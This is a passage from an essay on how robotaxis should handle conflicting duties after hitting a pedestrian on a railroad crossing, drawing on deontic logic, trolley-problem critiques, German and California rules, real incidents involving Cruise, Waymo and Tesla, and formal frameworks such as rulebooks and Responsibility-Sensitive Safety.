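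Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, showed in 1963 that such obligations cause trouble in formal logic. The simplest logics of obligation treat a statement as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where everyone does everything they should. If not hitting the pedestrian is obligatory, no ideal world contains a collision. The statement "if the car has hit the pedestrian, it stays put" is then true in every ideal world, because the "if" part is never true there. For the same reason, so is "if the car has hit the pedestrian, it drives away at full speed". Both statements therefore count as obligatory, so the logic gives no guidance after the collision.

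The usual fix is to rank the imperfect worlds as well. After a collision, the car should then do whatever it does in the best of the worlds where the collision has happened. A designer can easily leave this ranking out. If a planner's only safety goal is to avoid contact, that goal gives no basis for choosing between actions once contact has occurred.

### The argument against fixed rules

A fixed rule is an instruction settled in advance that ties a listed trigger to a set action, such as "after a collision, hold still". The argument that no list of them can be enough has four premises and a conclusion:

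1. Each duty has a general trigger, such as an injury or a closed gate.
2. Several triggers can hold at once when no available action satisfies all the duties.
3. Which duty should then yield depends on facts that vary by degree, such as how soon the train will come and how likely it is that someone is under the car.
4. A fixed list settles which duty yields before anyone knows those facts.
5. Therefore any finite list gives the wrong answer in some situations.

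One objection to the first premise is that legislators often write the exceptions into the law. Section 23333 of the Vehicle Code, which concerns stopping on toll bridges and similar crossings, bans stopping except when "necessary to avoid injury or damage". Every duty could have a clause like this. But a planner can't apply that exception until something works out what is necessary on the particular bridge. Lawyers call this kind of instruction a standard, as opposed to a rule. Britain has chosen a standard for driverless cars as a whole, requiring them to drive as safely as a "careful and competent" human. A standard avoids the conflict between rules by leaving the decision to whoever applies it, which in a driverless car is the software.

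An engineer could try to keep the car out of situations that trigger conflicting duties at the same time. Section 22526 already works this way, since a driver who enters a crossing only when there is room beyond it will rarely have to stop on the rails. A robotaxi could go further and wait whenever a pedestrian is near the track. Avoiding these situations is good policy, and it probably prevents far more harm than any choice the car could make once in them. But it can't prevent every case, because someone can run out after the car has entered the crossing. A car that waits for every distant pedestrian will also hold up the traffic behind it, and some of those vehicles may be standing on another track.

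The objection to the third premise is much better. Rules can contain thresholds. For example, a rule could keep a car still after a collision on a crossing unless the lights have been flashing for eight seconds. That is wrong for a passenger who is asleep, so the engineers add a condition about the passengers, and then another about how far the car has to move. Each addition makes the list longer but the remaining mistakes smaller. Near the point where moving becomes better than waiting, the two are about equally bad, so a threshold that is slightly off does little extra harm. If harm always changes gradually with the facts, engineers can make the worst mistake as small as they like by adding enough thresholds, and the conclusion would still be true but would hardly matter.

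Harm doesn't always change gradually, though. If a wheel stops just short of someone's chest, they may be unhurt, but another ten centimetres could kill them. Thresholds also help only with the facts on the list. If the list omits whether the pedestrian's coat is caught on the bumper, two very different situations will count as the same, however finely the other facts are divided. So the argument is strongest when the important fact is one that nobody listed.

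The fourth premise may also count against learned driving systems, since they too are finished before the car sets off and will be wrong in some situations. But a list fixes the action for each combination of triggers, while a learned system fixes a way of getting from the scene to an action, so it also produces an action for combinations that nobody listed. Only testing can show whether that action is good. The argument is a reason to look beyond lists, but it is not evidence that a learned system does better.

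A list that is sometimes wrong may still be the better choice overall. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that every rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should. People can still be right to follow a rule, because they may make more mistakes when they judge each case. Suppose that out of 100,000 collisions between cars and pedestrians, ten happen on a track with a train coming. A car that always stays still after a collision will be wrong at most ten times, while a car that judges each case and makes a mistake in only one of every 1,000 ordinary collisions will wrongly drive on about 100 times, perhaps with a person underneath.

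These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a serious objection to letting the car use its judgement after every collision. The objection is much weaker for collisions on railroad tracks, which are on the map. If the car holds still everywhere else, its errors of judgement can only occur in collisions at crossings, where the fixed rule also works worst. The engineers could also keep the rules and rank them by priority.

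Rules also offer predictability and accountability. A firefighter who crawls under a robotaxi needs to know that it won't move, not just that it will probably judge correctly. An investigator can compare what the car did with what the rule required, but with a learned system must rely on records of what the car detected and estimated. California requires a recorder that stores sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep the data for three years. In the crossing case, the important decision comes after the collision, so if the car then drives off and meets no train, the required recording may end just before that decision. Companies can record more, and anyone who wants to hold a learned system to account should insist that they do.

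### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

The crossing case differs from the trolley problem, although the two are easy to confuse because both involve rails, a vehicle and several lives at risk. In the version Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where it will kill five people or steer onto one where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. Philosophers use such cases to find out whether killing is worse than letting die, and they specify the facts so that nothing else can affect the answer.

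In the crossing case, the driver has not been told that a train will arrive in 14 seconds or that the pedestrian is behind the left front wheel, but it can gain time and information. It can unlock the doors, tell the passengers to get out, listen for the pedestrian and call the railroad, and sometimes one of these actions removes the danger for everyone. In the trolley problem, the single person is safe unless the driver turns, but the train threatens a pedestrian trapped under a car on the rails even if the car stays still.

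Foot's analysis applies to the robotaxi in one respect. She thought her tram driver should steer towards the one person, because the driver would be killing people either way and should kill as few as possible. The robotaxi is more like that driver than like a passer-by who lets people die, since it took its passengers onto the rails. If it stays there and a train hits them, its operator can't claim to have merely failed to rescue them.

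The best-known attempt to apply such dilemmas to cars is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018. Participants saw pictures of a driverless car with failed brakes and chose who should die. The scenes varied the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the victims, and whether they were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians. They also varied whether the pedestrians were crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve. The experiment collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was small. Answers also differed between groups of countries, and the preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group that included many Asian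 countries.

The participants were volunteers, mostly young men, so the results don't represent the public. The more basic objection is to the method. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had already argued in 2016 that programming a car differs from a trolley case in three ways. Many people make the decision together and in advance, instead of one person making it on the spot. They have to consider legal and moral responsibility, which trolley cases leave out. And they deal with risks, whereas the trolley driver knows what each choice will do. All three differences apply to the crossing case.

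Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that trolley cases distract people from mundane driving decisions, such as how fast to approach a crosswalk with a blocked view. Cars make that choice millions of times, so a small change can affect more people than any decision in a dilemma. He also doubted that a car would often have enough control to choose its victim but not enough to avoid the crash. At a crossing, the mundane choice is whether to enter, and that choice matters more than anything the car does after hitting someone.

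Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that real dilemmas are rare, and that a car could hardly tell when it was in one or act in time. They thought engineers should aim to avoid harm in general. The crossing case supports their point about detection, since the car may not know where the pedestrian is. Their point about acting in time fits less well, because a car stopped on the track with the lights flashing has perhaps 20 seconds and precise control over its wheels, far more than a car with no brakes would have.

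Some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine have replied that cars face such trade-offs even if no single crash looks like a dilemma. A car that keeps further from a cyclist moves closer to oncoming lorries, and over millions of miles this shifts injuries from one group to another. That is a good reason to ask who bears the risk. But designing a crossing policy doesn't require knowing whether the public would save an athlete over an old man, so the argument does little to justify asking them.

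### German rules on dilemmas

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing down an official position. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. In the eighth, the commission held that decisions in true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend on the actual situation and the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved. Nobody can therefore clearly standardise these decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission noted that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but may not be to blame. A court makes that judgement afterwards about a particular case, so programmers can't easily turn it into a general instruction for software.

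The ninth rule forbids distinctions by age, sex or physical or mental condition, which rules out using most of the preferences the Moral Machine measured. It also forbids setting one victim off against another, but allows that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Finally, it says that those who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who don't. This seems to put the pedestrian in the crossing case first, since the passengers chose the ride. But moving the car isn't a sacrifice if the train would otherwise hit the pedestrian as well, whereas crushing the pedestrian to escape a train that was unlikely to come is. Applying the rule therefore requires an estimate of how likely the train is to come and whether it would hit the pedestrian.

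In July 2021, amendments to Germany's Road Traffic Act allowed driverless cars in approved areas. The Act requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act doesn't settle whether the system should consider the number of people at risk.

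German law treats the broken gate differently from California's open exception. If a car could continue its trip only by breaking a traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition and suggest possible manoeuvres to a remote human supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. A car caught between lowered gates would therefore have to stop and ask before driving through. But the Act also defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the greatest possible safety for passengers and others, and a stop on a railroad track does not meet that definition.

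## Stopping as the default, and where it fails

German law requires a driverless car to stop in the safest possible place, but the definition most engineers use is weaker. SAE International's standard J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition. A user or an automated driving system may put the car in this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Either stopping in the current lane or pulling over can count.

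In J3016's definition of a "minimal risk condition", "stable" means only that the car will stay as it is. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the remaining risk need not be the lowest available, despite the term's name, and that J3016 disclaims any safety scope. The definition doesn't require the car to compare stopping places, so a car that stops across a railroad track because a sensor has failed could arguably meet it.

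### Why designers chose stopping

On most roads, stopping is a good response to doubt. A car at 25 miles an hour has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 5 miles an hour, and stopping removes all of it. The software can stop the car without first interpreting the scene, which is useful because failure to interpret the scene is often the reason for stopping. Stopping can also be undone, unlike driving over a person, because a stationary car can drive on once somebody has worked out what is happening.

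This reasoning assumes that whatever is approaching can stop or steer around the car. Drivers on a city street usually can, but a train can't steer, and a freight train can't stop in time.

Stopping also causes problems for other people. Fortune (2025) quotes a San Francisco resident who found five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment during the December 2025 power cut. His Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. A stopped car may also need help from remote staff to get going again. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, speculated that Waymo's cars could not have received this help if the outage had cut all wireless communications.

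On 1 March 2026, a stationary Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Newswav reports that the car pulled into a parking garage about a minute after a police officer tried to reach the company through the car's speaker, but Land Line reports that an officer moved it. The head of the local ambulance service did not believe the incident had affected the emergency response, but a longer delay could have affected it.

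Pulling over avoids much of this trouble because it clears the lane. But it is harder than stopping, since the software has to detect what is around and underneath the car before moving it.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. He suggests that this criticism may be why Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, programmed its cars to pull over immediately after some collisions. The only reason given in the published investigation is that the cars were meant to reach a minimal risk condition.

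Koopman's account of the collision draws on two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. Parts of the technical report are heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, so their admissions of failure are fairly strong evidence.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then began to cross at the far side of the intersection, against her signal. The table gives the times in seconds before and after the robotaxi hit her.

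| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software drops its track of her and detects her only intermittently afterwards. |
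| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| +1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her. |
| +5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest. |

Exponent found that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. To stop in 21.5 feet, it would have needed to brake at about 5.2 metres per second squared, or about 6.9 if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to act. Tyres can manage that on a dry road, but the software would have had almost no time to react. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable, and that a car which brakes sooner for unidentified objects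 will also brake more often when it doesn't need to. He argues that even a slightly faster response would have reduced her injuries.

Several seconds earlier, the robotaxi had an easier chance to avoid the collision. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing in front of it, because a learned model predicted she would be out of its path by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left it less time to react when the Nissan threw her back. California law requires a driver who approaches a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as needed for the pedestrian's safety, and Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken that rule.

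The software also had enough information to foresee the first collision. Its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with an impact, but apparently it had no way to represent two other road users hitting each other. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a car knocking a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. Exponent accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or steered away.

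### Why the robotaxi moved again

After the impact, the software had to classify the collision. It relied on its tracking of the woman just before contact, when the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software wrongly recorded a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact.

That response is reasonable when another vehicle scrapes the doors, since nobody is likely to be underneath. Here it made the robotaxi start moving again about 0.05 seconds after stopping. An error in its map also contributed. The car had requested help from Cruise's remote staff in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. The staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

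The robotaxi dragged the woman 20 feet at speeds of up to 7.7 miles an hour. A camera on the left side could see her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, and Koopman suspects that its training data contained no similar images. Her body resisted the car's movement so strongly that the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 miles an hour. The software treated this as a loss of traction and gradually stopped the car. Otherwise, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

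Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for design gaps as well as failed parts. Cruise's chief executive called the collision an "edge case". Koopman's main criticism is that the car moved after the collision. An alert human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and investigated before driving on, as Exponent also acknowledged. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. He also thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

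Emergency crews, called by a bystander, arrived within eight minutes and asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called for help, although the remote staff knew the car had hit someone. She survived with severe injuries, and Cruise reportedly settled with her for $8 million to $12 million.

Cruise did not mention the dragging to reporters or in its first two reports to federal regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software. Cruise told regulators that a car with the new software would have stayed still in the same collision. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives that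 far in three and a half weeks to eight months, so a robotaxi company can't treat a person under the car as too unlikely to plan for.

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 had a better outcome. NHTSA (2026) records that a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school, during drop-off hours. According to the NTSB, the child had run out between two vehicles, and the car was braking and travelling at 17 miles an hour when it hit her. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost at once, and a remote worker in Michigan called 911. It is unclear whether Waymo's software would have recognised a person trapped underneath, but a car that stays where it stopped doesn't need to detect a trapped person to avoid dragging them.

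Both collisions support staying still after hitting someone. The only benefit of the Cruise car's movement was a clearer lane, and it dragged a woman about six metres (20 feet) down a San Francisco street. A robotaxi with its rear half over the rails might need to move only three or four metres to get out of a train's path, but that could drag someone in the same way over a shorter distance.

### Phoenix

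Stopping put a passenger in danger in Phoenix on 7 January 2026. WSOC-TV's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* reports that a Waymo car stopped on a new light-rail track with a train approaching. After the passenger got out, the car drove along the track near another train.

Accounts of the car's movements differ. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) describes it reversing down the track, while GDN Online reports that it tried to go forward and then reversed briefly. GDN Online's version fits most of the other accounts. It adds that the train stopped at a station a few metres from the car, so the danger may have been smaller than it looked in the video. The passenger couldn't have known that, and was right to leave. Getting out was also risky, because trains were approaching from both directions.

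Waymo did not publicly explain the incident. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* suggests that the car was using an old map that didn't show changes from nearby construction, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether software or remote staff directed the car after the passenger left. The case does show that stopping can leave a car with no obvious next move. A planner that has misclassified a track as a road may be unable to identify which direction leads off it.

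### Austin

The car in Austin on 7 March 2026 was right to stop for the crossing's flashing red lights, but it stopped too close to the track. Newswav reports that the crossing's arm came down onto its roof. The car was about 8 feet from the nearest rail, roughly half the minimum distance that Texas advises. Waymo described it as "acting conservatively" because it began to brake as soon as the lights flashed. KNUE, a Texas radio station, also reported that the car braked gently enough to avoid being struck from behind.

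The car could have braked harder and stopped before the arm, or it could have carried on. The arm landed on the roof and the front of the car was about 2.5 metres from the rail, so the arm was probably no more than about seven metres from the rail. The car began to slow about 13 metres before the arm. To get clear from there, it would have needed to travel at most about 27 metres, including its own length and the width of a single track. At 22 miles an hour that takes under three seconds, a small part of the minimum warning time.

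So the car would probably have been safe if it had kept going, although it would have passed a flashing red light. Keeping going would be a bad general policy, because traffic beyond the track may be stopped and a planner can misjudge the car's distance from the crossing. But the compromise between the two options left the car nearer to the train than either would have.

The fear of a collision from behind is reasonable. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of one at a crossing in Mountain View, California, in February 2026. The gates had just lifted, but the red lights were still flashing, so the Waymo car stayed where it was. An SUV waiting behind it then drove into its rear. The collision damaged property but reportedly injured nobody.

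However, a collision from behind is much more dangerous for a car that has stopped 2.5 metres from a rail. Suppose a car of the same weight hits it at 20 miles an hour and the two move off together at 10. If only the front car is braking, as hard as its tyres allow on a dry road, they slide nearly three metres. The gentler stop made a collision from behind less likely, but such a collision could have pushed the car into a train. Waymo's cars had a similar problem with freeway construction zones, which they sometimes entered because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

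Newswav reports that Waymo acknowledged a second bad stop, which makes it less likely that the first was just bad luck. In that case, a car travelling at about 20 miles an hour also stopped past the gate, 2.5 metres from the track. Waymo said that its cars had crossed railroads safely millions of times, but no train was coming on most of those crossings, so the total is weak evidence of how the cars respond to the lights. BGR reports a more useful figure from the company, of over 300 similar cases without trouble. If the lights came on late in all of those cases, two failures would be a rate of about one in 150, which is too high for stops beside a train. However, the company's description is too vague to be sure that the two counts cover the same kind of case.

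### San Diego

The car that broke through the gate in San Diego had stopped in the worst place of the three. *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* (Asianet Newsable) cites local reports that it reached the trolley tracks after an apparent wrong turn. When the car reversed, it broke the gate arm and, according to Mondo, its own rear window. A Waymo employee later drove the damaged car away.

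Reports disagree about the date, but Monday 16 November seems most likely. SicurAUTO.it gives that date, while Asianet Newsable gives Tuesday 17 November. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, follows Asianet Newsable but notes that people were sharing the video on the 17th, so the later date may be when the video spread. Mondo uses a phrase that can mean either "last week" or "last Sunday", which would be the 15th.

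The disagreement about passengers matters more. If the station guard is right that two people got out as the gates came down, the car was empty when it reversed, and the manoeuvre protected only the car and the people on the trolley. In that case, the car had also stood on the track for some time with people aboard, and they removed the most urgent danger themselves by getting out.

Nobody outside Waymo seems to know who or what ordered the reversal. Asianet Newsable credits the car's "automated sensor" but names no source. Mondo also describes the car as reversing by itself, but a guard standing outside could not have seen whether a remote worker had approved the move. If the software acted alone, Waymo's planner can break a traffic rule to escape a greater danger, and if a person approved the move, the company's staff can sometimes respond before a trolley arrives.

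The San Diego transit agency told reporters it was in contact with Waymo and the state's Public Utilities Commission and would report the case to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo declined to answer questions about the case. On 23 November, The Machine Record still listed only press reports and no document from a regulator or court.

All three incidents became known through bystanders' videos. People rarely film a car that stops correctly at a gate, so we can't use these incidents to estimate how often stopping near a track goes wrong. They do show that it can go wrong even when no person, animal or other vehicle is blocking the car.

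### Tesla's driver assistance at crossings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature has also made mistakes at railroad crossings. Despite the name, the version in customers' cars is a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible for taking over. In September 2025, NBC News reported on six Tesla owners who described problems with the feature at crossings. Four of them supplied videos, and NBC found seven more online. In some cases the car failed to stop for flashing lights or a lowering gate, and the driver had to brake.

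A count like this can show that a fault exists but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many crossings the cars handled correctly. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using the feature and said it would also look at railroad crossings.

In the most serious failure, in June 2025, a freight train struck a Tesla in Pennsylvania that had turned onto the track, reportedly with the feature switched on. The people inside had already got out. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Drives Down Train Track, Waymo Gets Stuck In Intersection* (2025) asked why the driver of a Tesla that turned onto train tracks hadn't taken over as soon as it began to turn, and suggested that the driver had trusted the feature too much.

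When a Level 2 car can't resolve a situation, it can rely on the driver to take over, although that works badly if the driver has stopped paying attention. A robotaxi has nobody to hand control to, so it needs a default action it can take without help, which is usually to stop.

### Testing both defaults on the crossing case

A default is the action a system takes unless it has good reason to do something else. In the crossing case, the car could default to staying still after it stops or to clearing the way. The table applies each default to four real incidents, starting from the moment the car first stopped.

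| Incident | Stay still | Clear the way |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco | The car doesn't drag the woman | The car drags her, as it did |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | The car waits, as it did | The car drives off beside a child who has just fallen |
| Waymo, Phoenix | The car remains on the track, and the passenger has to get out | The car leaves the track if it can tell which way leads off |
| Waymo, San Diego | The car remains between the gates as a train approaches | The car breaks the gate and gets clear, as it did |

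Staying still is better in the first two cases, and clearing the way is better in the other two. An engineer could therefore write one rule that the car stays still after hitting a person and another that it clears the way when it has stopped on a track. These rules would handle all four incidents correctly, because no car in them had both hit a person and stopped on a track. In the crossing case the robotaxi has done both, so the rules conflict.

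Ranking one rule above the other doesn't solve this. If staying still always takes priority, the car stays in front of an oncoming train even when the pedestrian is standing safely beside the car. But a car that always puts clearing the track first may drag someone off it when no train is coming.

A short wait is better. The car could stay still for a few seconds after the contact, look for the pedestrian, unlock the doors and ask for help, and then move if the lights are flashing and nobody is underneath. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff after any collision. That would probably have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, since the staff connected within about five seconds and could see that the car had hit someone.

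On a railroad track, the warning time limits how long a car can wait. Suppose that the car waits until ten seconds after the lights start and that the train arrives at the 20-second minimum. If the pedestrian is standing clear, the car can drive gently for ten metres in about four and a half seconds and be off the track with more than five seconds to spare. If the pedestrian may be underneath, the car has to creep, and four metres at half a metre per second takes eight seconds, which leaves two. If the car stops on the track when the lights have already been flashing for five seconds and then waits ten, it has only five seconds left, which is too short for the same creep.

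## Ranked rules and their limits

Staying still after a collision and clearing a railroad track are both good rules, but neither should always take priority over the other. Ranked rules are a more flexible version of this rule-based approach. Engineers write a set of driving rules, accept that the car will sometimes have to break one, and rank them so that the car may break a lower-priority rule to keep a higher-priority one.

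*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in Austin that calls for ranked rules. A scooter rider fell out of the bike lane into the road in front of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic, but it missed the rider. The video doesn't show how Waymo's software made that choice, but a ranking that puts avoiding collisions above staying in the lane would give the same result.

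### Rulebooks

The best-known formal version comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that assigns a number to a complete outcome, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it. Zero means the outcome complies with the rule, and a higher number means a worse violation.

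A rule that measures how badly it is broken is useful even when the car has to break it. If some speeding is unavoidable, a rule that counts the seconds above the limit still favors slowing down, while one that returns 1 for any speeding does not. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to human bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even if it will still hit someone. They treat no outcome as infeasible, because a car has to do something even when all its options are terrible. A planner with this kind of score can therefore still compare its options after a collision.

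A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial order, so engineers may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. The planner picks a path that no other path beats. If the engineers rank every rule in a single list, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

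Suppose a robotaxi with two passengers is on a railroad track, with a queue ahead and a lowered gate behind. A train will arrive in 20 seconds, and there are no pedestrians nearby. The rulebook has three rules. The rule against harming people ranks highest, and the two below it are not ranked against each other. The numbers are invented.

| Path | Harm to people (kilojoules) | Time on the track (seconds) | Gates broken |
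|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| Wait for the queue to move, then drive forward | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Reverse through the gate at once | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The figure of 16 kilojoules is the energy two 70-kilogram passengers would gain if a train at 15 metres per second brought them up to its own speed. Staying is worse than both other paths. Reversing breaks a gate, but avoiding harm to people ranks above avoiding that damage. Each of the remaining paths does better on one of the two unranked rules, so neither is better overall and the planner may choose either.

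A car designed to rank minimizing time on the track above avoiding damage to the gates would reverse, as the one in San Diego did. If the ranking were switched, the car would wait for the queue to move, even if that took 19 seconds, because in a strict ranking no amount of time saved justifies breaking a gate. The 19 seconds would also be only a forecast, and the train would hit the car if the queue moved two seconds late.

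Censi and colleagues tested how the ranking of rules affects a car's choice in an unavoidable collision. They gave the planner of a research car false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and its braking was limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner selected a path that swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it selected a path that stayed in the car's lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

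There is a case for the second order, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But it allows a faster impact to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues think that engineers shouldn't make such choices, and that national or global regulations should set the main priorities for safety and liability after a public debate.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Fault is also central to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on counting crashes. They estimated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause no more than one death per billion hours, and start again after every change to the planning software.

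The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others haven't given it. It should be careful where visibility is limited. And it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate a safe following distance. They assume that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up during its response time and only then starts to brake. The minimum safe distance is:

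d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ is the speed of the front car, and t is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at no less than b. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles an hour), t is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The four terms are then 7.5, 0.25, 32 and 14.1 metres. Subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a safe distance of about 25.7 metres. These values are illustrative, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones. If engineers assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the distance would rise to almost 40 metres. That assumption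 would make normal traffic impossible at high speeds.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again, and a car that has already stopped must not start. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. They extend the argument to sideways movement and show that if every car follows the rules, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for forward movement with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) points out that the original paper didn't examine the logical consequences of its rules, and translates the rules into a formal logic of obligation to do so.

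This guarantee is valuable but of little use after a crash, because the proof shows only that no collision follows if the gap is safe at the start. In the crossing case, the collision has already happened and the gap is zero. If engineers applied the following-distance rule to a person lying against the bumper, the car would have to stay on the track until the train arrived. The fifth rule doesn't resolve the case either, because creeping off the track avoids one accident but may cause another.

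A model of who causes a crash also leaves out most of what a driver owes people afterwards. Even if the Nissan's driver was entirely to blame for both impacts in the Cruise collision, the robotaxi should not have dragged the woman.

### ScenicRules

In 2026, two research teams published benchmarks, or standard tests, for driving under several rules at once. One of them, ScenicRules, tests driving software. Chang and colleagues collected 19 rules from earlier research and gave each a violation score. There are more than 10^35 ways to order 19 rules if some may stay unranked, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups.

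The groups cover immediate safety, keeping to the correct part of the road, extra safety margins, precautions against possible dangers, predictability to others, progress, and passenger comfort. Their order can change with the situation. An ambulance on duty may put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, while a car with weak brakes should rank safety margins higher than usual.

The researchers checked their rules against human judgement using a public data set of 92 driving scenes in which people had compared pairs of possible paths. A single fixed ranking of the rules agreed with the overall human preference on about 81% of pairs. This is a good result, since individual people typically agreed with that preference only about 84% of the time.

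Letting the order vary by scene raised agreement to about 86%. In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The fixed order favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. This is evidence that priorities depend on context, but Chang and colleagues seem to have chosen each scene's order using the same human answers they scored it against, which weakens the evidence. They also kept the immediate safety group at the top throughout, so they did not test conflicts within that group, such as the crossing case.

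They then ran two simple driving programs through 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on California collision reports, with 30 variations of each. One program followed a set path, and the other had learned to drive by trial and error. The programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the program and the type of scenario. These rates include runs in which the car only passed a little too close to a vehicle on its right, so the benchmark is more useful for finding which rules are broken together than for its overall rates. None of the 19 rules concerns railroad tracks or what to do after a collision.

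### DriveCombo

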